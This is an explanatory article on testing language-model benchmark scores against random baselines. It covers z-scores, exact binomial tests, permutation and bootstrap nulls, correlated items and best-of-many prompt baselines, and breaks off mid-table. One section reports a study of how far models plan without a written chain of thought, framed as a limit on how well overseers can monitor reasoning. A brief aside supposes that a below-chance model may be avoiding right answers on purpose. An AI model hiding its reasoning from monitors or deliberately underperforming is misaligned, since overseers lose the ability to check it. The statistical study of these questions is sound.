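# Testing language model scores against random baselines: z-scores, p-values and the choice of null distribution

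## How a score is compared with chance

Researchers measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks called items. The usual score is the share of items a model gets right. Many benchmarks offer a short list of answers to each item, so a program that picks at random gets some right, averaging 25% on a four-option test. A model that scores 33% on such a test may know something about the subject or may have been lucky. A statistical test against a random baseline estimates how often chance alone would do as well. The tester must first define exactly what chance means. There is usually more than one way to do this, and the choice can affect whether a score looks impressive or ordinary.

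### Eight cups of tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher described the classic example of such a test in 1935, and an anthology reprinted his description as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. The woman knows that there are four of each and has to sort them into the two groups.

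Fisher counted the possible selections to find how often a person without this ability would succeed. There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four cups one after another. Each set of four can be picked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 distinct sets. Only one is correct, so someone who cannot tell the cups apart has a 1 in 70 chance, or about 1.4%, of sorting them perfectly.

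The null hypothesis is the explanation that a test is meant to rule out, here that the order of milk and tea has no influence on her choices. The null distribution is the spread of scores that would occur if the null hypothesis were true. Of the 70 possible selections, 1 contains all four milk-first cups, 16 contain three, 36 contain two, 16 contain one and 1 contains none. The chance level is the average of that distribution, two cups out of four. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. For a perfect score, it is 1/70.

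Suppose she gets three of the four right. Of the 70 possible selections, 16 get three right and 1 gets all four, so the p-value is 17/70, about 24%. Fisher justified counting the better result too by imagining the frequencies swapped, with 1 selection getting three right and 16 getting all four. Three right would then be a rare score, but it would not be evidence of skill, because a guesser would often do better.

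Fisher took 5% as the customary cut-off, and researchers still call a result with a p-value below it statistically significant. An experiment can be too small to produce such a result. With three cups of each kind, there are only 20 possible selections, so a guesser gets every cup right one time in 20. Even a perfect score would then have a p-value of exactly 5%, which is not below the cut-off.

The figure of 1 in 70 also depends on what the taster knows. Fisher considered a variant in which a coin toss decides separately for each cup whether the milk goes in first, so the number of milk-first cups can be anything from zero to eight. There are then 256 equally likely patterns, and eight correct judgments have a p-value of 1/256. Seven correct judgments are still significant at the 5% level, since only 9 of the 256 patterns (3.5%) contain at most one mistake. The same eight correct answers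 are stronger evidence in this variant because a guesser doesn't know how many cups had milk first.

### A worked example with 198 questions

The same reasoning applies to a benchmark. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It has 198 questions and a random baseline of 25%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Suppose a model answers 66 of them, or one third, correctly.

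Take as the null hypothesis that the model picks one of the four options with equal probability, independently for each question. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, which describes the count of successes in a fixed number of independent trials that all have the same chance of success. With N items and a success probability of p, its mean is N × p and its variance is N × p × (1 − p). ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applies the same formula to benchmark scores. Here it gives:

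- null mean: 198 × 0.25 = 49.5
- null variance: 198 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.125
- null standard deviation: √37.125 = 6.09
- z = (66 − 49.5) / 6.09 = 2.71

The z-score in the last line is the observed score minus the null mean, divided by the null standard deviation. The model did 2.71 standard deviations better than an average guesser. If the null distribution has the bell shape of the normal distribution, a printed table turns that number into a probability, and for 2.71 the table gives about 0.003. (An exact sum of the binomial probabilities gives about 0.005, because the binomial moves in whole steps and leans slightly to the right.)

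That p-value is one-sided, meaning it counts only scores of 66 or more. A two-sided p-value also counts scores equally far below the mean (33 or fewer) and comes to about 0.007. The one-sided version is suitable for testing whether a model beats guessing. A tester who also wants to detect scores like 33, which is just as hard to reach by luck, should use the two-sided version. A model that scores far below chance is probably avoiding right answers that it can recognise, unless the marking is wrong. The tester should pick a version before seeing the score, because switching to a one-sided test afterwards halves the p-value without any new evidence.

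A p-value of 0.003 means that a model that was guessing would have a 0.3% probability of getting a score at least this extreme. People often misread it as the probability that the model was guessing, which also depends on how plausible guessing was before the score was known.

### Simulating, shuffling and resampling

Many scores have no formula for their null distribution, so the tester has to generate it by computer. Two methods are common. People often confuse them with a third procedure, the bootstrap, which uses almost the same code but serves a different purpose.

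The most direct method is to simulate random answerers. A program picks an option at random for each of the 198 questions, marks the result, and repeats this 10,000 times. For a four-option test this only reproduces the binomial distribution, but simulation becomes useful when the chance level is unknown. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) studied whether people and ChatGPT treat grammatical phrases as units. Each participant saw one sentence with some words removed, and had to guess the rule and apply it to a new sentence. The score was the share of deletions that formed a complete phrase. The chance level depends on the sentences, so Liu and colleagues estimated it with a program that deleted random runs of adjacent words from the test sentences 1,000 times. Both people and ChatGPT deleted complete phrases more often than the program did.

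Deleting words at random is a weak baseline, and Liu and colleagues added a stronger one. They trained a small neural network that had information about each word and its position but no other experience of language. After one example, the network did little better than random deletion (p = 0.22 in English), but after about 50 it matched the human participants. Testing the network showed, as random deletion could not, that word properties and positions were not enough for a network of this kind to find the rule from one example.

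A permutation null is a null distribution built from the model's real answers. The program randomly reassigns all 198 answers to the questions, scores the result, and repeats. Shuffling preserves how often the model chose each option, so if it chose option C on 40% of the questions, every shuffled version also has C on 40% of them.

This difference can reverse the conclusion. For example, if C is the correct answer to 66 of a benchmark's 198 questions, a model that always answers C scores 66. Compared with simulated answerers who choose evenly among the four letters, that score has a z-score of 2.71 and a p-value of about 0.003, as worked out above. If the model's own answers are shuffled instead, the p-value is 1, because every shuffle of 198 identical answers also scores 66. Both calculations are correct, because the model was not choosing evenly among the letters but also showed no ability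 to tell one question from another.

In general, the mean of the permutation null is the model's share of answers with each letter times the answer key's share of that letter, summed over the letters. If the key is balanced across four letters, the mean is 25% whichever letters the model prefers, which is a good reason to balance keys. The permutation null is a matched null, meaning a random chooser that shares chosen features of the model's behaviour. Fisher's 1 in 70 also comes from a matched null, because every selection he counted has the four-four split that the taster knew about.

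Shuffling assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, shuffling the labels doesn't change the probability of the data. A benchmark that mixes yes-or-no items with four-option items breaks this assumption, because shuffling can assign "yes" to a question about the boiling point of a solvent, where it is wrong regardless of the model's ability. The usual fix is to shuffle only within groups of similar items.

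The bootstrap also starts from the model's own results, but it keeps each answer attached to its question. The program draws 198 questions with replacement from the benchmark's 198, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on that sample, then repeats the process. The spread of these scores estimates how much the score would vary if the benchmark had contained other questions of the same sort. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the questions as a draw from a much larger, unseen population. For a plain average over many questions, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because the formula √(s(1 − s)/N), where s is the observed score, gives the same standard error.

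For 66 out of 198, the formula gives a standard error of 3.35 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 27% to 40%. The bootstrap scores cluster around the model's own score of 33%, while the scores of random answerers cluster around 25%. The bootstrap distribution can't serve as a null distribution, because the observed score would fall near the middle of it for any model. But one can legitimately check whether the interval contains 25%. Liu and colleagues used random deletions for comparisons against chance and the bootstrap for comparisons between conditions.

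### How small a p-value can get

Once a program has produced N scores under the null hypothesis, the p-value follows from a count. If g of the N simulated scores reach the observed one, then

p = (g + 1) / (N + 1).

With 10,000 simulated answerers on the 198 questions, around 53 would be expected to get 66 or more right, which gives 54/10,001, or 0.0054.

The formula adds one to both g and N because, if the null hypothesis is true, the observed score is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulated scores. There are then N + 1 draws, and the observed one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. The probability that it ranks first is 1/(N + 1), the probability that it ranks first or second is 2/(N + 1), and so on. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) derives the formula along these lines for geneticists, whose software often reported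 g/N instead.

The simpler fraction g/N gives a p-value of zero whenever no simulated score reaches the observed one. The error is tiny for a single test, but Phipson and Smyth give an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each, in which about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. The usual corrections for running many tests multiply the p-values, which leaves a p-value of zero unchanged.

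The formula is exact only if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original arrangement. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains this condition and gives proofs. In practice, programs draw shuffles without checking for repeats, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too high and chance results less likely to be counted as significant. In one example from Phipson and Smyth, with 252 possible arrangements and 100 random shuffles, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080.

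The formula also limits how small the p-value can be. If no simulated score reaches the observed one, g is 0 and p is 1/(N + 1), which is just under 0.0001 with 10,000 simulations. A model that answered all 198 questions correctly would get this same p-value, even though the probability of doing so by guessing is 1 in 4^198. A p-value of one in a million requires about a million simulations. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 random deletions, so they could get no p-value below 1/1,001. Each "p < 0.001" against chance in their study therefore means that none of the random runs matched the participants.

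One way to estimate p-values below the floor is to fit a smooth curve to the largest simulated scores and read the p-value off its extension, as Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026) do in *permApprox*. This saves computing time but requires an assumption about the curve's shape where there are no data.

A cruder way is to compute z from the mean and standard deviation of the simulated scores and look it up in the normal table. This can give a p-value of one in a billion from only a hundred simulations. The p-value is right only if the null distribution is normal far out in its tail, and null distributions are often skewed, with a long tail of high scores. For example, a test might have 50 short-answer items, with a guesser having a 1% chance of getting each one right. The null mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.70. A model that gets 3 right has a z-score of 3.55, for which the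 normal table gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The true probability that a guesser gets 3 or more right is 0.014, about 70 times higher, so the score is not significant at the 1% level, although the table implies that it is.

Geneticists have faced this problem on a larger scale. In a numerical example from *MicrobiomeGWAS* (Hua, Song and colleagues, 2022), the null distribution is only mildly skewed. At z = 5, the normal table gives a p-value of 0.00000029, but 100 million shuffles give 0.000039, more than a hundred times larger. NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a tutorial on comparing protein and DNA sequences, calls converting z to p a mistake when we don't know how the distribution's tail behaves. According to the tutorial, if 100 random comparisons all score lower than the real one, this shows at most that p is likely below 0.01. The z-score still fairly describes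 how far a result lies from the null mean, because only the conversion to a probability assumes a normal distribution.

### Significance and size

Dividing the score and the null mean by the number of items gives another form of the z-score, which shows what drives it:

z = √N × (observed share − chance level) / √(chance level × (1 − chance level)).

For a fixed advantage over chance, z grows with the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark with 100 times as many questions gives a z-score 10 times as large. The table below shows this for a model that gets 27% of four-option questions right, with the GPQA Diamond example in the last row.

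| Items | Correct | Score | z | One-sided p (normal table) | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.46 | 0.32 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 270 | 27% | 1.46 | 0.07 | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 2,700 | 27% | 4.62 | 0.000002 | 2.7% |
| 198 | 66 | 33.3% | 2.71 | 0.003 | 11.1% |

At 10,000 items, a score of 27% is very strong evidence against guessing, but the model is still nearly useless. The last column shows this with the chance-corrected score, (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. For 27% it is 0.02/0.75, or just under 3%. It can be read loosely as the share of questions the model would have to know if it guessed on all the others. The model with 66 correct answers out of 198 has a chance-corrected score about four times as high as the model with 2,700 out of 10,000, although its z-score is much lower.

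Even 11% is modest. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that, on the full GPQA set of 448 questions, skilled people from other fields scored 34% with unrestricted use of the web, and experts in the field scored 65%. Corrected for chance, those scores are 12% and 53%.

Small tests can miss real ability. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) examines models that control robots, using tasks with two possible outcomes. It treats any score within a band around 50% as not significantly different from chance. The band's width is based on the standard error at chance, √(0.25/N), where N is the number of trials. With 100 trials and a 5% cut-off, the band extends about 10 points to each side. A model whose true success rate is 55% would score inside it roughly four times in five, so a score within the band is poor evidence that the model has no knowledge. Fisher made the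 same point about his tea-tasting experiment. With eight cups, misplacing one pair makes the result non-significant, but with twelve the taster can misplace one pair and still reach significance, since the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is 37 in 924, or about 4%.

When items differ in format, a single chance level doesn't fit them all. *AusClinBench* (2026), which marks language models against current Australian clinical policy, sets a chance level for each item. It gives a guesser a probability of 1/2 on a yes-or-no field, 1/N on a choice among N listed values, and 0 on a number or free text. If an item has several fields, the benchmark multiplies their probabilities, so an item with one yes-or-no field and one choice among five has a chance level of 1/10. It then corrects each item's score for chance and averages the results. A wrong answer counts as −1 on a plain yes-or-no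 item and −1/9 on the two-field item, so a pure guesser's expected average is zero.

The chance baseline of zero for numerical answers assumes that a guesser has no idea which numbers are likely. Such a guesser would almost never be right, but one who has noticed that medical rules often use figures such as 7, 14 or 28 days will sometimes be right without knowing the rule in question. If a model guesses this way, a baseline of zero would make its corrected score too high, by an amount that depends on the items.

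### What a rejection establishes

A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis used to calculate it, but it does not show which alternative is true. Fisher required a null hypothesis to be exact, because only an exact hypothesis gives a definite distribution of scores. In his tea-tasting experiment, "she cannot tell the cups apart" is exact, but "she can tell them apart" is not, because it covers everything from a faint advantage to perfection. For the same reason, a high p-value leaves the question open. Fisher wrote that the null hypothesis is "never proved or established, but is possibly disproved".

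Fisher also showed how a correct rejection can mislead. Suppose that every milk-first cup also contained sugar. A taster who could not taste the order of pouring would still group the sweet cups together, and would get either all of them right or all of them wrong. The frequency of a perfect score would then be 35 in 70 instead of 1 in 70. Benchmarks can contain similar clues. If the correct option tends to be the longest, a model that always picks the longest option will score above 25%, with a tiny p-value, without knowing any physics. Putting the options in random order removes clues from position but not from length. One check is to show the model only the options. This gives a partial-input baseline, which is the score of a system denied the part of the input that the test is meant to require.

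Reporting only the best of many results can also produce a small p-value, and *Beware the Null Hypothesis* (Forman and Cohen, 2005) provides special tables for that case. Even for a single planned test, Fisher did not think one significant result was enough to demonstrate a phenomenon, because a one-in-a-million coincidence does happen about one time in a million. He required that experimenters know how to run an experiment that would rarely fail to give a significant result.

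Choosing among alternatives is just as hard when two scores are compared. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. One explanation they offered was that the original problems had leaked into the training data. ICLR Blogposts gives another. In the one published template, the new numbers were larger than the originals, and small models make more mistakes when adding larger numbers. The post estimated that this alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 percentage points on that template, compared with an observed drop of 5.9 points across all the problems. For Llama-3-8B the estimate was under one point. A test that rejects "the two versions are equally hard for this model" is consistent with either explanation,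 and distinguishing them requires new problems with numbers of the original size.

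## Detecting planning ability with an exact binomial test

A tester who generates the items from scratch can rule out more explanations for a score. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) did this in *The Depth Ceiling* to measure how many steps ahead a language model can plan without writing anything down. Models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers can read those steps for signs of trouble. Reading them is less useful if a model can do long calculations internally, so Xu and colleagues looked for the depth at which models stop beating a random guesser.

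### The task and the rule

Each item is a star-shaped network in which k chains of equal length branch from a central node. The length of the chains is the planning depth. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, with random numbers as node names, and the names of the central node and the node at the end of one branch. It has to answer with one number, the name of the first node on the path from the centre to that end. The branches all look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the chain link by link before it answers.

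The random guesser picks one of the k nodes next to the centre and is right with probability 1/k. This baseline assumes that the centre's neighbours have already been identified. A network with ten branches of three nodes has 31 nodes, so naming any node at random would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 10% for picking a random neighbour of the centre. The smallest model in the study, a 1.6-million-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch, got about 6% right on such networks. It had not reliably learned even to name a neighbour of the centre. A model that beats 1/k must have some information about which branch is the right one.

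Xu and colleagues left out depth two because the answer is the node that the list pairs with the target. A model could copy that node without looking ahead, so a significant score would not be evidence of planning.

If a model gets n of N questions right, its p-value is the exact binomial probability of n or more successes by guessing:

p = Σ (from i = n to N) C(N, i) × (1/k)^i × (1 − 1/k)^(N − i),

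where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of N.

At the usual 5% level, a model facing 100 two-way choices needs 59 correct (p = 0.044), since 58 correct gives p = 0.067. No score has a p-value of exactly 5%, because the number of correct answers is a whole number, so the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis for 4.4% of guessers. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a test of whether one sentence follows from another in two Cameroonian language varieties, has 114 items and a chance level of one third. Its threshold is 47 correct (p = 0.047), and 46 is not enough (p = 0.070).

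Xu and colleagues used a much stricter cut-off of 0.00001. They tested each depth with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches and credited a model with planning at that depth if it passed at least one of the five tests. Someone guessing at random has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing so. The table shows the scores needed to pass a test of 100 questions. The last column gives them as chance-corrected scores, which Xu and colleagues call "skill".

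| Branches (k) | Chance level | Correct answers needed out of 100 | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 72 | 0.440 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 55 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 25% | 46 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 20% | 39 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 10% | 26 | 0.178 |

### How deep the models got

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) most of the models on the task. They trained each model on problems of a single depth and gave it feedback only on its final answer. The small model and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, learned to plan three steps ahead. Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B reached four, and Qwen 3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached five. None of the fine-tuned models learned depth six. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it only through prompts, with its hidden reasoning switched off. It reached depth five with instructions alone (zero-shot prompting)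 and depth seven when the prompt also contained three solved examples (few-shot prompting).

Models that had learned depth five still beat chance on networks up to depth eight, even though they could not learn the deeper networks when trained on them directly. Language models that learned to write out the path solved networks of depth 20 after about 20 training updates. The main difficulty is therefore discovering the method from final answers alone.

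Most of the fine-tuned scores are close to either perfection or chance, so the exact cut-off hardly matters for them. But the results don't fit neatly with a single ceiling. At depth five, Qwen 3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches and at chance with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only with four. There is no obvious reason why four branches should be harder than both three and five, so luck in training probably plays a part. The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of test questions, but not in training. Only repeated training would show how often a model learns the method.

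The one-sided test also counts partial success as failure. Some fine-tuned models scored well below 1/k on networks deeper than those they had trained on. Xu and colleagues found that 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors were nodes on the correct branch but at the wrong distance from the centre. The model had found the right branch, which a guesser cannot do reliably, and then stopped tracing too early.

### What a small test misses

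The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null hypothesis is false. It depends on how large the real ability is, how many items there are and how strict the cut-off is. The next table gives the power of a test with 100 two-way choices.

| True success rate | Power at the 5% level (59 needed) | Power at the 0.00001 level (72 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24% | 0.04% |
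| 60% | 62% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 99% | 38% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 98% |

Under the strict rule, a model that is right 70% of the time would usually fail the test for beating chance. That is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding false alarms, as long as nobody treats a failure as evidence that the model is guessing.

*The Depth Ceiling* also tested its models on different numbers of questions. The small model and the Qwen models answered 2,048 questions in each setting, while the GPT models answered 100 because of the cost. Without fine-tuning or examples, Qwen 3-32B had a chance-corrected score of 0.12 at depth four with five branches, meaning it got about 30% right where random guessing would get 20%. On 2,048 questions, a chance-corrected score of about 0.05 is enough to pass the binomial test. On 100 questions, a model with the same ability as Qwen 3-32B would need 39 correct answers to pass,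 and would do so about 3% of the time.

Converted back into counts, GPT-5.4's zero-shot scores at depth six were 55, 47, 42, 38 and 25 correct out of 100, for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. It was one correct answer short of the threshold with five branches and again with ten, so Xu and colleagues reported that it failed to reject random guessing at depth six and put its zero-shot limit at five. Across all five tests, however, GPT-5.4 got 207 of the 500 questions right, while a guesser would average 138 with a standard deviation of 9.5, which gives a z-score of 7.2. GPT-5.4 clearly had some ability to plan six steps ahead without examples, and the reported limit of depth five comes from splitting the evidence into five small tests. The few-shot limit of seven comes from tests of the same size, which could also have missed a weak ability at depth eight.

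A tester can calculate in advance how many items a test needs, but has to assume how good the model is. *KinyaMed* (2026) does this for recall, the share of critical cases that a system catches. To have at least 80% power to show that recall exceeds 91%, a test needs 1,535 items if true recall is 93%, 365 if it is 95%, and 145 if it is 97%.

Pairing two models' answers to the same questions can raise the statistical power of a comparison without adding questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with versions altered to run more efficiently. The test counts only questions that exactly one version answers correctly. If the two are equally accurate, each such question is equally likely to favour either, so the exact binomial test applies with a probability of 1/2. In one case, this gave a p-value of 0.000017 for an accuracy drop of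 only 0.79%.

### When the normal approximation fails

Xu and colleagues would have put GPT-5.4's zero-shot limit at six instead of five if they had used z-scores and the normal table. With ten branches, a guesser averages 10 correct out of 100 with a standard deviation of 3, so GPT-5.4's 25 correct answers at depth six have a z-score of 5. The normal table gives a p-value of 0.0000003, but the exact value is 0.000013, about 45 times larger and just above the cut-off. By the normal table, even 23 correct answers would have met the cut-off.

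With two branches, both methods put the threshold at 72, because the binomial distribution is skewed only when the chance level differs from 50%. The methods differ more on small tests. *AgenticPosesRanker* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can pick out how a molecule fits into a protein. It has ten items and a chance level of about 7.7%, and uses the exact test for this reason. For three correct answers, the normal table would give a p-value of 0.004, but the exact value is 0.036.

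The normal approximation also makes error bars less reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval (the score ± 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The percentage was lower for smaller benchmarks, and bootstrap intervals had the same weakness.

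The standard interval fails most visibly at extreme scores. Its width depends on the observed score, so a model that gets ten out of ten has an interval from 100% to 100%. A z-score against chance avoids this problem because its standard deviation comes from the null distribution.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that a z-test would not reject when the test uses the standard deviation implied by that rate. For ten successes out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. The Bayesian interval initially treats all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results, and it gives nearly the same range here. Bowyer and colleagues generated their data under the same assumption, which favours the Bayesian method, but it still generally did at least as well as the standard interval when they varied the data. The older Clopper–Pearson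 interval, built directly from the exact binomial, always contains the true success rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is usually wider than necessary.

### Correlated answers to related questions

The binomial test is exact only if the null hypothesis produces a binomial distribution, which requires the items to be independent. The star networks meet this condition because a program chooses the target branch at random for every item. A model whose choice is unrelated to that branch can therefore be right at most 1/k of the time on average, even if its choices follow a regular pattern, and its success on one network does not help predict its success on the next.

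Benchmarks written by people often lack this protection. Suppose a reading test has five questions on each passage. If answers are picked independently at random, the number correct still follows the binomial, even if the questions are related. But a model that has not understood a passage may settle on one interpretation and use it to answer all five questions, so it tends to get them right or wrong together. Its average score may still be 25%, but its total will vary more than the binomial predicts. A preference for particular answer letters can have similar effects.

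The design effect measures the extra variance. Take a group of m items whose results each have variance v, with a correlation of r between any two. The variance of the group's total is the sum of the m variances plus a contribution of r × v from each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

m × v + m × (m − 1) × r × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × r).

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect. With five items per group and r = 0.5, it equals 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the variance triples and the standard deviation grows by a factor of √3. In the earlier example of 66 correct answers out of 198, the z-score would fall from 2.71 to 2.71/√3 = 1.56. The one-sided p-value would rise from 0.003 to 0.06, and the result would no longer be significant.

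According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), standard errors that allow for groups of related questions can be over three times the naive ones on popular benchmarks. *KinyaMed* treats its effective sample size as closer to the number of seed phrases than to the number of items, because its items are variations on a small set of seeds. But these adjustments don't carry over directly to a test against guessing. Much of the correlation in a capable model's results arises because some passages are easier than others, and that doesn't affect a model that understands none of them. The null distribution depends on the correlation in the results of a model like that, and testers seldom know that correlation. A cautious alternative is to score whole passages and treat each passage as one observation.

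Even the corrected standard errors need a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on them were still too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage at every benchmark size.

### Repeated runs

Repeated runs on the same items form the most extreme kind of group. A model that always gives the same answers might get 55 of 100 two-way questions right, for a p-value of 0.18. If a tester runs it ten times and counts 550 correct out of 1,000, the binomial p-value drops to 0.0009, although the last nine runs added no information. The correlation between runs is 1, so the design effect is 10, and dividing the new z-score by √10 restores the old one. *CamSpokenNLI* treats agreement among its three runs on the same items as a sign of consistency, not as independent replication.

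Repeated runs of real models fall somewhere between identical and independent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems, with two prompts. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98. Treating all the runs as independent would therefore make the error bars for predicted performance on new problems about half as wide as they should be. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so more runs would add little. For the median model, even unlimited runs would narrow the error bars by only 14%.

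The same pooled error bars are about twice as wide as they should be for predicting a model's score on another run of these 99 problems, because the differences in difficulty between the problems are then fixed and add no uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between a model's answers to one question prediction noise, and the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. Repeating a fixed benchmark reveals only prediction noise. Wang finds that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Extra runs can therefore be worthwhile for comparing models even where they add little precision to a single model's score.

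Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, seem to depart further from the binomial. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek modelled results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. They report that scores often vary more between repeated evaluations than the binomial predicts, especially for agents. A beta-binomial distribution, in which the success probability itself varies, fitted both benchmarks much better. The beta-binomial's variance formula has the same form as the design effect. Using this distribution barely changed the ranking of the agents, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws in software, found the same excess variation in repeated passes over the same code.

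Both analyses allowed for differences in ability and difficulty, so hard and easy tasks alone cannot explain the excess. An agent may be suited to a particular task, which would give all its runs on that task the same advantage, so the excess need not mean that one run influences the next.

Repeated judgments by AI graders can be just as misleading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses several ratings of each answer to estimate how often such graders accept wrong answers. The binomial interval missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 settings, and the beta-binomial interval missed it in about a quarter of them. For a test against chance, a simple precaution is to average the runs on each task first, so that 100 tasks with five runs each count as 100 observations, not 500.

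## The best of 200 prompts against the best of 200 random guessers

Reporting only the best of several runs, unlike averaging them, makes the comparison with chance unfair. Researchers often do this with prompts. A model's score can change a great deal with the wording of the instructions or the choice of solved examples, so they try many prompts on the same labelled questions, called a validation set, and report the highest score. The usual chance level is the average score of one random guesser who takes the test once. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes a fairer comparison, between the best of t prompts and the best of t random guessers. The average score of that best guesser is called the maximum random baseline.

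### From one guesser to the best of many

The number of questions that one guesser gets right follows the binomial distribution, as before. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of the n questions right. The best of t guessers gets at most k right only if all t of them do. If the guessers are independent, the probability of this is

P(best ≤ k) = F(k)^t.

The best score is exactly k if it is at most k but not at most k − 1:

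P(best = k) = F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t.

Weighting every possible score by its probability gives the baseline:

maximum random baseline = (1/n) × Σ (from k = 0 to n) k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t].

With t = 1, this is the ordinary chance level.

The p-value needs even less work. If one guesser reaches the observed score with probability p, then all t guessers miss it with probability (1 − p)^t, and at least one reaches it with probability

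1 − (1 − p)^t.

Suppose a prompt gets 61 of 100 two-way questions right. The probability that a single random guesser does at least as well is 0.018, which is significant at the 5% level. If the prompt was the best of 200, the p-value is instead the probability that at least one of 200 random guessers does as well, which is 1 − (1 − 0.018)^200, or about 0.97. The table shows how the p-value changes with the number of guessers.

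| Guessers (t) | Average best score on 100 questions | Average best score on 1,000 questions | Probability that the best gets 61 or more of 100 | Correct answers out of 100 needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.018 | 59 |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 0.16 | 64 |
| 50 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 0.59 | 66 |
| 200 | 63.6% | 54.3% | 0.97 | 68 |

Yauney and Mimno give a rounded baseline of 57.5% for the best of ten random guessers on 100 questions. Reaching that baseline on 1,000 questions would take more than 10,000 guessers, so the correction matters most for small validation sets.

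A prompt can beat the maximum random baseline without reaching significance, because the baseline is only an average. A prompt with 64 correct answers beats the 63.6% baseline in the last row, but the best of 200 guessers gets 64 or more about half the time, and a prompt needs 68 to be significant.

### How many published-style results fail

Yauney and Mimno tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2, OLMo, Falcon and an instruction-tuned relative of each. They made the setting deliberately hard by quantizing the models to 4 bits, which stores the weights at low precision. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark collection BIG-bench Lite, each cut to at most 200 questions. For each model and task, they tried prompts with one, two or four solved examples. At each of these three lengths, they sampled up to 200 sets of examples and kept the best score,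 which gave 6 × 16 × 3 = 288 results.

Of the 288 results, 255 beat the ordinary chance level. But 56 of those 255, or 22%, fell short of the maximum random baseline. When Yauney and Mimno repeated the experiment without quantization, the share was 16%.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Four of the 16 tasks produced 44 of the 56 failures, including 12 each from formal fallacies and language identification, and eight tasks produced none. Yauney and Mimno also applied the baseline to other researchers' published scores and found fewer failures. Mizrahi and colleagues had tried ten phrasings of each instruction, and 3.3% of their above-chance results on one set of tasks and 6.0% on another fell below the stronger baseline. Sclar and colleagues had tried 320 prompt formats on tasks with 1,000 questions, and 9.8% of their above-chance results fell below it.

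### Predicting the score on fresh questions

If the stronger baseline is better at screening out luck, a prompt that beats it should be more likely to do well on new questions. To test this, Yauney and Mimno randomly split each task 100 times, putting three quarters of the questions in a validation set and the rest in a test set. For each split, they chose the best of 200 prompts on the validation set. The chosen prompt also scored above ordinary chance on the test set 73% of the time.

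| Rule for predicting an above-chance test score | Correct predictions | Prompts passing the rule that beat chance on the test set | Prompts beating chance on the test set that passed the rule |
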